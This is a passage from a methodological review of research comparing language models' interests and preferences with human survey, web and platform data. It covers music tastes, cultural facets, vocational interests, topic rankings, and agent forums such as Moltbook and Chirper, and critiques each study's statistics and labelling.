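A bigger problem with the 0.06 is that Cramér's V has no sign, so it can be just as high when fans of one genre avoid the other as when they like both. For hip-hop and bluegrass, V is 0.07 in the survey and 0.64 for GPT-4.1. In GPT-4.1's silicon sample, 18% liked hip-hop and 71% liked bluegrass. With those percentages, V would be only 0.30 even if every hip-hop fan also liked bluegrass, so a value of 0.64 must mean that hip-hop fans in the sample avoid bluegrass. It implies that about 9% of them like it, compared with about 85% of everyone else.

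The same reasoning establishes the direction of the association for 43 of the 136 genre pairs when the three models' results are combined. In 21 of these pairs, the models' results show fans of one genre as more likely than other people to like the second, and the average association among real people is 0.33. In the other 22 pairs, the models' results show fans as less likely to like the second, and the average among real people is 0.16. So the pairs with a negative association in the models' results tend to have a weaker association among real people.

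Giving those 22 pairs a minus sign raises the correlation with the survey across the 43 pairs from about 0 to about 0.75, if the survey's own associations are treated as positive, as most of them must be. The figure for all 136 pairs would probably be lower, because the pairs whose direction can be worked out tend to have the strongest associations. Still, the result suggests that the models' answers reflect much of how tastes go together but greatly exaggerate the associations, whereas the figure of 0.06 would normally be read as showing that they reflect none of it.

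### Exaggerated differences between groups

The exaggeration probably comes from the persona prompts, which contained only seven facts about each person, such as age, race and income. People's tastes also depend on their friends, their parents and what was on the radio when they were 15. A model given only the seven facts has to base most of the variation in taste on them.

Ma and colleagues estimated how much each characteristic affected the chance of liking a genre, with the others held constant. White respondents in the survey were 12 percentage points more likely than others to like bluegrass and 11 points less likely to like hip-hop, compared with differences of about 50 and 43 points in the silicon samples. Women were 11 points more likely than men to like Broadway musicals in the survey, compared with 56 points in the silicon samples.

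Some effects disappeared or changed direction. Women in the survey liked country music more than men did, by 5 points, but this difference almost disappeared in the silicon samples. White respondents were somewhat more likely than others to like pop, while white personas were about 17 points less likely to. Income had almost no effect on whether real people liked classical music, jazz or opera, but personas with higher incomes liked all three more, as real people might have in the mid-twentieth century.

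Ma and colleagues also tested whether models imitate some people less well than others. For each respondent, they calculated the Jaccard distance (1 minus Jaccard similarity) between the genres that the person liked and those that the silicon counterpart liked. The average distance was 0.02 larger for white respondents, contrary to the common worry that models do worst with minorities. However, the distance was 0.06 smaller for white respondents on popular genres and 0.09 larger on unpopular ones. Whether the models imitate white respondents better therefore depends on which genres a researcher includes, much as the choice of category scheme can reverse a rank correlation.

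Ma and colleagues offer a second explanation for the errors, which fits the evidence better than agreeableness does. People often write about what music means, for example that opera is for the elite and hip-hop is for the young, but few write down everything they like. A model trained on such text would learn the stereotypes and miss the weaker patterns that a representative survey finds. This might also explain why silicon samples have done better on politics, which people discuss explicitly. In an earlier study by Argyle and colleagues, personas based on GPT-3 gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the vote in 2012, against 40.4% in a survey. But vote choice is also much easier to predict than taste across 17 genres, because it is a single question with two main answers.

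The study didn't ask the models to state what percentage of Americans liked each genre. Research on opinions suggests this would have worked better, because models usually describe a population more accurately than they simulate it.

### What people consider important in their culture

The study of cultural facets by MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues uses human data from a survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries, conducted between September 2024 and January 2025. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author, reports the survey. Respondents described in their own words the "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they considered most important. The facet study used the answers from Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea.

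MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues wrote 85 prompts about a country and ran each one five times, which gave 425 responses per country from each of three now-old models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compared the shares of the 11 facets in the responses with those in the survey answers. GPT-4o came closest to the survey answers in France, Italy and Mexico, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest in the other six countries. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest scores.

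The study draws three main conclusions, each of which depends on how the comparison was designed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku match people less well in countries that are culturally further from the United States, while Gemini 2.5 Pro shows no clear trend. All three models describe cultures in an even, encyclopaedic way that obscures people's priorities. Their errors are also so similar, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98, that changing models would hardly help.

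### Different questions and different labelling rules

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What they consider most important in their own culture | Mostly a general description of the country |
| Texts per country | 302 to 529 | 425 per model |
| Labeller | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Labels per text | One | Every facet mentioned |
| Extra category on the labeller's list | Other | History |

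The 85 prompts are variations on five basic requests, only one of which mentions culture. The others ask for things like everything the model knows about a country. None of the prompts asks what the country's people consider most important. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues acknowledge this difference and defend it by saying they wanted to see how models respond to realistic requests, which is a sensible aim. But a request for everything is likely to produce an encyclopaedic answer, so such an answer is weak evidence that the model misjudges what people care about.

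The labelling rules make a flat result even more likely. The labeller was instructed to choose one category for each survey answer, but to list every facet mentioned in a model text. A long description of Japan will probably mention food, temples, customs, festivals and clothing, and each counts equally, even if the text spends one sentence on food and five paragraphs on temples.

The published percentages show that each person contributed one label, which confirms the first rule even though the paper prints examples of survey answers with several labels. For Mexico, the percentages correspond to 160 answers about architecture, 50 about customs, 34 about food and smaller numbers for the rest. These add up to 302, the number of Mexicans in the survey. Japan's figures likewise add up to its 320 respondents.

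In one example printed in the paper, a Japanese respondent named shrines, temples, visits to graves and several festivals. The paper lists four facets for this answer, but the answer counted towards only one of them in the percentages. The same list would have counted towards all four if a model had written it.

Suppose, for example, that every person and every model text mentions architecture, food and customs. The labeller has to choose one facet for each person and always picks architecture, but it labels all three for the model. Architecture's share is then 1 for people, while each of the three facets has a share of one third for the model. The overlap coefficient is 0.33 and the cosine similarity is 0.58, although the people and the model mentioned the same facets.

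The quality check could not have caught this, because it measured how often labels were wrong and not how many were missing. The researchers reviewed 258 labelled survey answers and found that 97% of the labels were correct. The problem is easy to fix by running the second set of instructions on the survey answers, which would show how much of the mismatch remains.

### Does the match get worse with distance from the United States?

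The trend rests on nine countries, so one or two of them can have a large influence on it. It may also partly reflect how concentrated the human answers are. A model that gave all 11 facets equal shares everywhere would have no cultural bias of any kind, but its cosine similarity would still vary by country:

| Country | Cosine similarity of a completely even model |
|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.71 |
| France | 0.68 |
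| Germany | 0.63 |
| South Korea | 0.59 |
| Indonesia | 0.55 |
| India | 0.54 |
| Italy | 0.54 |
| Mexico | 0.52 |
| Japan | 0.50 |

France and Germany are near the top because their respondents spread their answers more evenly over the facets. Japan is at the bottom because 56% of its answers went to architecture. A model with nearly even shares would therefore seem to match France and Germany better than Japan, India or Indonesia, which would look roughly like a Western bias.

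This can't be the whole explanation. Italy and Mexico don't fit the pattern, and MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues found the same trends with Pearson correlation, which evenness doesn't raise. If all three models are nearly even, it is also odd that Gemini 2.5 Pro shows no trend. The finding may well be right, but the cosine scores would be better evidence if they were reported with the even model's score for each country.

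The human samples also differ in age. In the survey's table of ages, every Indonesian respondent is either 18 to 24 or 35 to 44, while the French sample covers all ages. Age may therefore explain some of the difference between the two countries.

### Why the models' errors correlate at 0.97

MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues correlated 99 errors per model, one for each facet in each country. All three sets of errors contain the same human figures, so they would be similar even if the models had nothing in common.

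The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that two models' shares are unrelated to each other and to the people's shares. If the human shares have standard deviation σ_h and each model's shares have standard deviation σ_m, the expected correlation between the errors is

$$r=\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_m^2}$$

The numerator is the variation that the two sets of errors share, which comes entirely from the human data, and the denominator is the total variation in each set. Within a country, the published human shares have a standard deviation of about 0.126, mainly because architecture's share is so large. If the models' shares are nearly even, with a standard deviation of 0.02, then r = 0.0159/(0.0159 + 0.0004), or about 0.975. The study's three correlations were 0.968, 0.971 and 0.977.

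A standard deviation of 0.02 would mean that most facets have between 7% and 11% of a model's mentions. The 0.02 figure is an assumption, but it agrees with the study's description of the models as balanced. If the true figure were 0.04, the errors of unrelated models would correlate at about 0.91, and a result of 0.97 would be some evidence of a shared bias.

The study's results for individual facets are a little more informative. When the researchers correlated the errors on each facet across the nine countries, the average correlation was 0.82, but for events it was only 0.35. For sport, the human shares hardly vary between countries, so the shared human figures can raise the correlation only a little. Yet events were the only facet on which the study reports a significant difference between models. The models probably do share some mistakes, as one would expect from models trained on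 similar text, but the figure of 0.97 is not evidence of this. Correlating the models' shares directly with each other would have avoided the problem.

### The same people give a different answer to another question

The human results in this comparison vary with the question asked. In the same survey, van Liemt and colleagues also asked people to pick the three of 19 social identities that were most important to them when thinking about culture. Religion or tradition was the most common choice, at 48%, followed by family at 39%. But religious rituals received only about 3% of the labels in the answers used for the facet study. The contrast is sharpest in Indonesia, where 68% of people chose religion or tradition, while religious rituals received 3.5% of the labels and architecture received 48%.

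The wording is part of the reason. The open question mentions artifacts first, and an artifact is a thing, so people named things. The list of 19 identities contained no buildings. The order of the questions may also have mattered. If the questionnaire followed the order in the survey's report, people had already ticked religion and family on the list when they reached the open question, and may not have wanted to repeat themselves.

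The labelling also explains some of it. The facet study classifies a Hindu temple in Ayodhya, the Buddhist temple of Borobudur, and Japan's shrines and temples as architecture, but many of the people who gave those answers seem more likely to have been thinking of religion than of architecture.

This affects what can be concluded about the models from the study. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues criticise the models for giving too much space to religious rituals and customs, which they describe as features that outsiders find exotic. Compared with the answers to the closed question, the models might have given religion too little space. A researcher who wants to know what a country's people find important in their culture would need to ask in more than one way before deciding that a model is wrong.

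### Vocational interests

Interest in kinds of work is the one area where psychologists have measured interests with standard questionnaires for decades. Most of these questionnaires use six types of interest, known by their initials as RIASEC: realistic, investigative, artistic, social, enterprising and conventional. Realistic interests include practical or outdoor work, for example, and investigative interests include analysing scientific problems.

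*The Career Interests of Large Language Models* (2024) gave a vocational interest questionnaire to GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Chinese models, ERNIE 3.5 and Spark 3.5, as if they were human participants. The questionnaire, the short form of the Interest Profiler from the US occupational database O*NET, measures how much a person would like various work activities. The models leaned towards social and artistic work, and these interests did not match the occupations in which they were most competent.

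The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old. It also had no human comparison group, so it couldn't show whether a lean towards social work, which many people share, is unusual. And the result may be weak evidence of preference, since companies train chatbots to be helpful, and a chatbot that describes itself as helpful will naturally answer that it would like to teach or care for people.

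Wang and colleagues measured something closer to a real choice by having models start work on the tasks they chose. They took 180 tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic work assignments, with 20 from each of nine sectors of the economy. Each of their 20 models saw 720 pairs of tasks from different sectors and chose one task from each pair. The researchers stopped the work after 300 tokens (a few paragraphs), but the models didn't know this in advance.

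Professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest, and real estate ranked lowest. Retail and finance also ranked low, while manufacturing and health care were near the middle. This pattern seems closer to investigative than to social interests, but it doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because the models and categories differ. Health care includes both nursing and paperwork, and a model might choose a health care task because of either.

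The models agreed only moderately. The correlation between two models' orderings of the nine sectors was typically 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to zero or slightly negative. For types of question, the typical correlation was 0.79. With nine sectors, a single correlation has to reach about 0.70 to be clearly above chance, so most pairs of models don't show clear agreement on their own. The agreement across all 20 models is more convincing, but it leaves room for considerable differences between models, so it would be misleading to speak of the career interests of language models in general.

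No published study still seems to compare the vocational interests of recent models with those of a human sample, although most of what such a study would need exists. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) covers RIASEC interests, among other traits. In *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, Stojanov (2026) had people complete a questionnaire on 91 psychological constructs and matched artificial personas to individual participants.

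A study of vocational interests could use the same design. Matching individuals would be better than comparing average profiles. With only six types of interest, a model's average profile and a country's would need a rank correlation of about 0.89 to be clearly above chance. Even then, the model's profile might match an average that resembles nobody in the sample.

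## Comparisons with what people ask and post

Survey answers depend on how a researcher words the question. Questions and posts on websites avoid that problem because people write them for their own reasons, but the results depend just as much on how someone collects and counts them. Borah and colleagues made the most direct comparison of this kind, between models' rankings of 16 topics and the number of Yahoo! Answers questions on each. The table shows each model's average correlation across the 18 countries.

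| Model | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Qwen-3-14B | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o | −0.20 | −0.29 |

None of these correlations is strong, since a single country would need about 0.50 to stand out from chance. Borah and colleagues conclude that people and models differ systematically, with models favouring family and music and people favouring arts, beauty and business. They suggest that LLaMA-3-8B came closest because it had more diverse training data and less training on human feedback, which can push larger models towards generic Western answers. Newer models have replaced all six, and both conclusions depend on the human rankings, which look odd.

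### Human interests in alphabetical order

These are the top topics that the paper lists for people in the nine countries with more than 300 questions.

| Country | Questions | Top topics, in the published order |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 570 | Arts, beauty, business |
| India | 526 | Arts, beauty, business, cars |
| Philippines | 476 | Arts, beauty, business |
| Italy | 388 | Beauty, business, music |
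| Canada | 382 | Beauty, business, games, pets |
| Brazil | 351 | Arts, beauty, business, computers |
| Singapore | 330 | Arts, business, computers |
| US | 330 | Beauty, business, cars |
| Australia | 308 | Arts, beauty, business, cars |

All nine lists are in alphabetical order. None of the other nine countries' lists are, although chance alone would produce one or two. If every order were equally likely and the countries were independent, the probability of all nine lists being alphabetical would be about 1 in 2.6 billion. The countries may share a real order of preference, which would make the coincidence less extreme, but that order would still have to match the alphabet. For India and Australia, the four topics are also the first four of the 16 alphabetically.

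The most likely explanation is that topics are tied. A program that sorts topics by their number of questions often leaves tied topics in their original order, which may well be alphabetical. Ties normally become rarer as samples grow, so ties at the top in the nine largest samples suggest that someone capped the number of questions per topic. If the cap were 40, for example, the UK's 570 questions could come from 14 topics with 40 questions each, with the other two topics sharing the remaining ten. A cap would also help explain why the US has fewer questions than the Philippines, even though Yahoo is an American company.

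This is an inference, because the paper's table of question counts gives a total for each country, not for each topic. The counts by topic would confirm or refute it, and they may be in the public code repository that the paper links to. If only the printed lists are alphabetical, the correlations may have used the true order. But the problem probably affected the rankings themselves, because when Borah and colleagues averaged the human rankings across all 18 countries, the topics that stood out were the first three alphabetically: arts and humanities, beauty and style, and business and finance.

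If it did, the correlations for half the countries mostly measure how highly a model ranks topics that come early in the alphabet. Family and relationships is eighth of the 16 topics alphabetically, music and entertainment is 11th, and society and culture is 15th. A model that puts these three at the top will score badly whatever people in the country are curious about. LLaMA-3-8B put arts or beauty in its top three for 16 of the 18 countries, GPT-4o and GPT-5 for only two each, and the other three models for between three and seven. This may be most of the reason LLaMA-3-8B came first and the two GPT models came last, in which case no explanation based on training is needed.

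Alphabetical order may also account for some of the patterns that the paper explains culturally. Borah and colleagues remark that British users ranked arts above politics despite the prominence of Brexit, but arts also comes before politics alphabetically. Other explanations don't fit the published lists. For instance, the paper describes Brazilians as preferring family and entertainment, but neither is among the four topics it lists for Brazil.

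The nine smaller countries have between 52 and 156 questions each, and five have fewer than 75, so noise would lower even an excellent model's score. LLaMA-3-8B's negative correlation for Mexico, for example, is based on 54 questions. The categories also add some noise because they include both "Beauty and style" and "Health and beauty", and a question about skin cream could go in either.

### What the models had to do

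LLaMA-3-70B ranked family and relationships first for 16 of the 18 countries. Across all six models, the topic came first in 62 of the 108 published rankings, but it came first for people only in Argentina. It is also the first topic in the paper's list. Borah and colleagues say they used the same list for all experiments and averaged three runs, and they don't mention shuffling the list when they describe their method. Some models may therefore have favoured the topic partly because it was listed first.

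Position can't explain everything, since beauty and arts come second and third on the list but rarely made the top three for most of the models. Family is also a plausible answer to the question. Shuffling the list on each run would have shown how much its order mattered. The order could also have raised a model's score. The list is roughly alphabetical, so a model that returned it unchanged would have a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with a fully alphabetical human ranking, far above the average for any of the six models.

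The prompt told models to consider a country's "cultural values, social priorities" and what its people "typically find most interesting in their daily lives". This asked for a belief about other people. A poor score might mean that the belief is wrong, but it doesn't measure which topics the model itself prefers. The prompt also didn't mention a question-and-answer site. A model could be right that family matters most in daily life in Italy even if the site is full of questions about make-up and tax, since Italians might take their family problems to someone they know.

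GPT-5 didn't always follow the instruction to use the listed topics. Its ranking for Australia includes "Sports and Recreation", and its ranking for Indonesia includes "Religion and Arts". Neither is among the 16 topics, so the correlations for those countries depend on how the researchers handled the extra entries.

According to the paper's abstract, models align more closely with Western countries, but that result comes from the style of the questions the models wrote, such as how ambiguous or open-ended they were. The topic rankings show no regional pattern. LLaMA-3-8B's correlations were highest for Argentina, France and Brazil and negative for Mexico and the UK. Each model also had to write ten questions per topic, so its questions couldn't show which topics it preferred.

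### Can training bring the rankings closer?

Borah and colleagues also tried to improve the match by fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B, that is, training it further on chosen texts. They used questions from Yahoo! Answers, from Reddit communities for Brazil, the UK and the Philippines, or from both. They changed all of the model's weights in some versions and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, in others. In half of the versions, each question followed a remark, written by GPT-4o, that might lead someone to ask it. They combined these options with training on either one country at a time or all three together, which made 24 versions.

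The best of the 24 fine-tuned versions used an adapter, Reddit questions from all three countries and the added remarks. Its average Spearman correlation across the three countries was 0.43, compared with 0.26 for the original model with a prompt. One other version beat the original, at 0.32. The remaining 22 did worse, and the lowest score was −0.50. The average for all 24 was −0.10, so fine-tuning generally made the match worse.

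A best score of 0.43 is not surprising after so many attempts. If 24 models ranked the topics at random, the best average over three countries would typically be about 0.29 with independent results for each country, and about 0.50 with the same human ranking in all three. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because Brazil, the UK and the Philippines are all among the countries with alphabetical lists. The improvement may be real, but a new set of countries would test it much better than the three the researchers used to compare the versions.

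Training on Yahoo! Answers alone never produced a correlation above 0.10 with the human rankings, although those rankings came from the same site. Learning to write people's questions evidently doesn't teach a model to rank their interests. Fine-tuning did consistently bring the models' style closer to that of people.

### What people say they read and what they open

Even an accurate count of questions would capture only one kind of interest, and people's behaviour doesn't always match what they say interests them. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) compared the categories that users of a mobile news app selected as ones they wanted to read with the articles those users opened between January and June 2026.

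Stated interests predict what people open, but not very well. For 77% of the 698 users with enough data, the category they opened most was among their stated interests, compared with 55% to 62% expected by chance. Park also compared each user's stated categories with the three they opened most. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.23, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 expected by chance.

The figure of 0.23 probably overstates the disagreement. The high chance level for the first result suggests that many users selected a lot of categories, or very popular ones. If someone selects eight categories and the three they open most are all among them, the Jaccard similarity is still only 0.38, because the lists differ in length. On the other hand, the app stored only the latest version of each profile, so any users who changed their stated interests to match their reading habits would have raised the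 agreement.

Clicks are also an imperfect record of interest. A click shows that someone opened an article, not that they read it. People can also open only what they notice. The app's recommendations seem to explain little of the gap, because they contained 11.3% of the articles people opened, barely more than the 9.1% expected from a comparable selection of the same day's articles. Headlines, notifications and category tabs also led people to articles, and a story's place on the screen may have mattered more than its subject.

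The choice of human reference can therefore determine the result of a comparison with models. A model that reproduced every user's stated interests perfectly would have a Jaccard similarity of 1 with the profiles but 0.23 with the clicks. A researcher who had only the clicks would report a poor match.

Stated interests can be more informative when the question forces people to make trade-offs. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults divided ten coins among eight posts according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Their answers give shares that researchers can compare with a distribution. The study then recorded which posts the same people engaged with in a mock feed, but it counted a gap only when someone engaged with low-quality news after giving it one coin or none. It would not count someone who gave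 most of their coins to serious news and then ignored it, although that is surely a common way for people to misjudge their own interests.

### Who chooses the topics on Moltbook?

Language models now post in public too, so researchers can count their posts by topic, as they do with people's. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents (programs that use a language model to act on their own), opened in January 2026. An agent typically visits on a schedule, reads what others have written, and may post or comment.

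But each agent's owner writes its instructions. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), these instructions determine what an agent believes and which topics it engages with, though some owners leave more freedom than others. One agent in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) is told to avoid controversial positions and to prefer commenting over starting new threads. That agent would barely appear in a count of posts, whatever its model might otherwise write about. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) found through interviews that owners mostly influenced their agents through source material, general direction and constraints, and seldom controlled individual posts.

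A count of Moltbook posts resembles the result of thousands of different persona prompts. The people who wrote those prompts are also unusual, because they were interested enough in AI to set up an agent. If their agents write a lot about AI, the owners' interests may be the reason.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how often people intervene. Agents normally wake every four hours or more, so evenly spaced posts suggest that an agent is following its schedule, and irregular ones suggest that a person is prompting it. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly, 54.8% irregularly, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six of the forum's most famous phenomena, including claims of consciousness and an invented religion based on crustaceans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

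Li's method gives good evidence of who triggered a post but weaker evidence of who chose its subject. For example, an agent whose owner told it to promote a cryptocurrency every four hours would look autonomous. In Li's data, promotional wording and other signs of human direction in the text were almost unrelated to timing. So even the 15.3% may be writing about topics their owners picked.

### Token posts and very busy accounts

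Most Moltbook posts are token operations, which have no topic in the ordinary sense. They are short pieces of code, usually under 100 characters, that claim units of a cryptocurrency for the agent that posts them. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts from the forum's first 61 days and found that 62.8% were token operations. Ayan removed them and grouped the remaining 815,735 posts with text by theme. The first column of figures below includes the token posts.

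| Theme | Share of all posts | Share without token posts |
|---|---|---|
| Token operations | 62.8% | – |
| AI, agents and tools | 10.9% | 29.2% |
| Cryptocurrency and finance | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| Moltbook itself | 3.2% | 8.7% |
| Consciousness, identity and memory | 2.8% | 7.4% |
| Everything else | 16.4% | 44.1% |

If the token posts count as finance, two thirds of agents' posts are about money. Without them, the figure is about a tenth. Removing them seems right for a study of interests, because an agent that repeats the same line of code to collect tokens is not discussing the market as an investor would. But this decision changes the result far more than the choice of score would, so any study of the forum should report whether it included them.

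How posts are sorted matters too. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, analysed only the titles of English posts from about the first week, grouped them into 150 clusters and sorted those by hand into six themes. They report a notable concentration on identity and consciousness, but that theme made up only 7.4% of the posts in Ayan's longer sample. The difference could come from the dates, the use of titles alone or how broad the categories were.

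A few accounts also write much of what remains. In Ayan's data, the top 1% of agents wrote 31.7% of the posts that were not token operations, while nearly 40% of agents posted only once. If the busiest 1% wrote 32% of the posts, all about consciousness, and each of the other agents devoted 5% of its posts to the subject, consciousness would make up 35% of all posts but only 6% of the average agent's. The 35% describes what a visitor to the forum would read, while the 6% is closer to what agents tend to write about.

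*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) identifies one account that published 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three and a half minutes. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments before the forum's operators intervened, and that their share then fell to 0.5%. A decision about four accounts could therefore change a count of comments by topic from one week to the next.

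Counting each agent once would only partly fix this. Li reports that security researchers found about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents the forum claimed, an average of 88 each, so one person's hobby could look like an interest shared by many agents. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, found a probable example among the 100 best-connected accounts of the first 12 days, where a tight group of 14 existed only to promote a cryptocurrency called Nano. Counting each owner once would be better, but the forum's public data don't reliably show who owns which agents.

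### Matched communities on Moltbook and Reddit

Reddit is the natural human reference for Moltbook, which copies its design. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) compared five communities with the same names on both sites: consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and offmychest, where people share personal troubles. They used 73,899 posts and comments from Moltbook and 189,838 from Reddit, all from the two weeks around Moltbook's launch.

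The researchers chose the five topics in advance, so the study can't show whether agents and people prefer the same ones. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) has the same limitation. It sorts Moltbook communities into the four domains it uses for Reddit, including gaming and relationships, and compares sentiment, toxicity and subjectivity within each. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* has no human data and describes this as its most important gap in external validity.

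A matched design can show whether a shared topic name means the same thing on both sites. Goyal and colleagues chose 15 important terms for each community and measured how differently agents and people used them in context. A distance of 0 would mean identical average use.

| Community | Distance between agents' and people's use of terms |
|---|---|
| Offmychest | 0.345 |
| Philosophy | 0.236 |
| Technology | 0.169 |
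| Consciousness | 0.077 |
| Trading | 0.076 |

Agents and people discuss trading in much the same terms, but the agents' version of offmychest is unlike the human one. A labeller that puts both under "personal troubles" would count them as a match, and an overlap coefficient could not show the difference.

Reddit has a community for consciousness, and the low figure for that topic shows that agents use its main terms almost as people there do. Ayan makes the common claim that agents' posts on consciousness, identity and memory have no obvious parallel in human social media, but for consciousness this similarity is evidence against it. Consciousness may still take up more of Moltbook than of Reddit. Goyal and colleagues suggest that models learned to write about it this way from the large amount of philosophy in their training data.

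Busy accounts affected these comparisons as well. Moltbook's communities at first seemed harder to tell apart than Reddit's, mainly because the same agents wrote in several of them. A third of the agents (33.8%) posted in more than one of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of Reddit users. When Goyal and colleagues trained a program to guess the community from the text, it was right 60% of the time for Moltbook and 74% for Reddit. When they kept only accounts that posted in a single community, accuracy rose to 80% for Moltbook and stayed at about 74% for Reddit.

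### A year of posts on Chirper

Chirper is an older site where every user is a language model. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), Hashemi and Macy analysed 7 million English posts that 32,000 agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024. The models behind those agents are now several generations old. Most agents began with a backstory, a personality description averaging 192 tokens, and then chose for themselves whether to post, reply, search or follow someone.

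Hashemi and Macy compared 46 topics from the backstories with 89 from the posts. AI, anime and cats were among the most common topics in the backstories, while popular topics in the posts included cats, conspiracy theories, AI versus humans and Yellowstone Park. Everyday subjects in the posts were closely related to the backstories, but others, such as rights for AI and the idea that the world is a simulation, were much less so.

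The posts also became less similar to the backstories over time. Hashemi and Macy attribute this to social influence, since agents became much more similar to those they followed over a year of contact. The same thing happened among 4,805 agents with no backstory, so shared instructions can't be the whole cause. But connected agents would also grow more alike if every agent on the site drifted towards the same style and subjects. The site's posts did become easier for a detector to recognise as AI-written, which is some evidence of such a drift. Comparing connected and unconnected pairs of agents over the same months would help to separate the two explanations.

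The 7 million posts represent far fewer than 7 million independent expressions of interest. Agents could look up trending posts by topic, and each agent had a memory of what it had already written. A subject that became popular by accident could therefore stay popular, which might be why Yellowstone Park ranked so high. Rerunning the site from the start could produce different favourites, but a single run can't show how different they would be.

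Hashemi and Macy judge some of the topics to be the same as humans' and others to be new, but they didn't measure the overlap by counting topics on a human site. The 4,805 agents without a backstory come closest to showing what models post about when nobody has given them an interest, although they spent that year among thousands of agents that had one.

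## What models write about when no topic is given

The Chirper agents without a backstory could still pick up subjects from the thousands of other agents they read. Kwon and Zou removed nearly everything that could suggest a subject by giving sixteen open models only a few neutral words or a punctuation mark to continue from. Each model wrote 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens each, making 256,000 texts in all. They chose open models because companies can add hidden instructions to models they run online.

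The 36 openings come in six styles, with six openings in each, and every text began with one picked at random.

| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Conversational softener | "Actually," |
| Chain of thought | "Let's break this down." |
| Declarative | "I want to talk about something." |
| Rhetorical question | "Shall we explore something?" |
| Research writing | "This article presents" |
| Punctuation | "?" |

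About 7% of the texts got stuck repeating a phrase, and Kwon and Zou cut these off where the repetition began. GPT-OSS-120B then labelled the texts with categories and subcategories of its own choosing. It could not classify 3.8% of them. Among the rest, 123 categories had at least 50 texts each, and together these categories covered nearly all the texts.

### Four families with different habits

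The sixteen models belong to four families and all date from 2024 or 2025. They are GPT-OSS-20B and 120B, DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, five Llama models from 3.1 to 4 Maverick, and seven Qwen models from the 2.5 and 3 series.

| Family | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming texts at advanced or expert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
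| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama | under 19.9% | 1.9% | 27.6% |

Programming made up 27.1% of GPT-OSS's output and mathematics 24.6%. Llama wrote literature most often (9.1%), with psychology at 7.6% and philosophy at 6.7%, but programming and mathematics were among the top five categories for every model family.

The models differ more in subcategories than in broad categories. Within programming, GPT-OSS mostly wrote about designing algorithms, Llama and Qwen about Python, and DeepSeek about Fortran. Two models could therefore write about programming equally often but have few programming topics in common.

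Not all of this writing is good evidence of interest. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspect that its training data contained a lot of them. A model given a fragment continues it as a likely document, so its topics partly reflect its training data. The topics aren't a reliable measure of ability either. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, but its scores on legal tests are not necessarily worse than those of other models.

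### Would another labeller find the same topics?

GPT-OSS-120B labelled its own texts, so it might have favoured its usual categories. To test this, Kwon and Zou had Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash relabel 32,768 of the texts. Each pair of models agreed on the category for 72% to 75% of these texts, and all three agreed on 63%. These figures count near-identical names such as "sport" and "sports" as one category.

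All three labellers put more than half of GPT-OSS's texts under programming and mathematics, so that finding doesn't depend on the model labelling its own work. The differences in difficulty were smaller when Gemini rated the texts, but it still rated GPT-OSS's as the most advanced.

Many of the disagreements were between related subjects, such as medicine and biology. Similarly, a Python program that solves a mathematical problem could reasonably go under programming or mathematics. This hardly affects a comparison between model families whose texts were sorted by the same labeller. But if a different labeller had sorted the human data, about a quarter of the texts might change category for that reason alone.

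The check also doesn't compare the labels with a human standard. Kwon and Zou labelled about 100 texts by hand and found human labelling costly and not reliable enough for such a wide range of topics. They looked over about 200 of GPT-OSS-120B's labels but didn't measure their accuracy. Three language models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement shows that the labels are fairly repeatable, but not that they are right.

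### How much depends on the opening words

Kwon and Zou also split the openings into random halves, each with three openings from every style, and compared the resulting topics. Over ten splits, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between halves was 0.053 for Llama, 0.056 for Qwen, 0.071 for DeepSeek and 0.075 for GPT-OSS. The leading categories were much the same in both halves, and they conclude that their main findings are robust.

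That seems right for differences between model families, but not for differences between similar models. The divergence between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B is only 0.06. Switching from one half of the openings to the other changes the topics about as much as switching between these two models, even though one is six times the size of the other.

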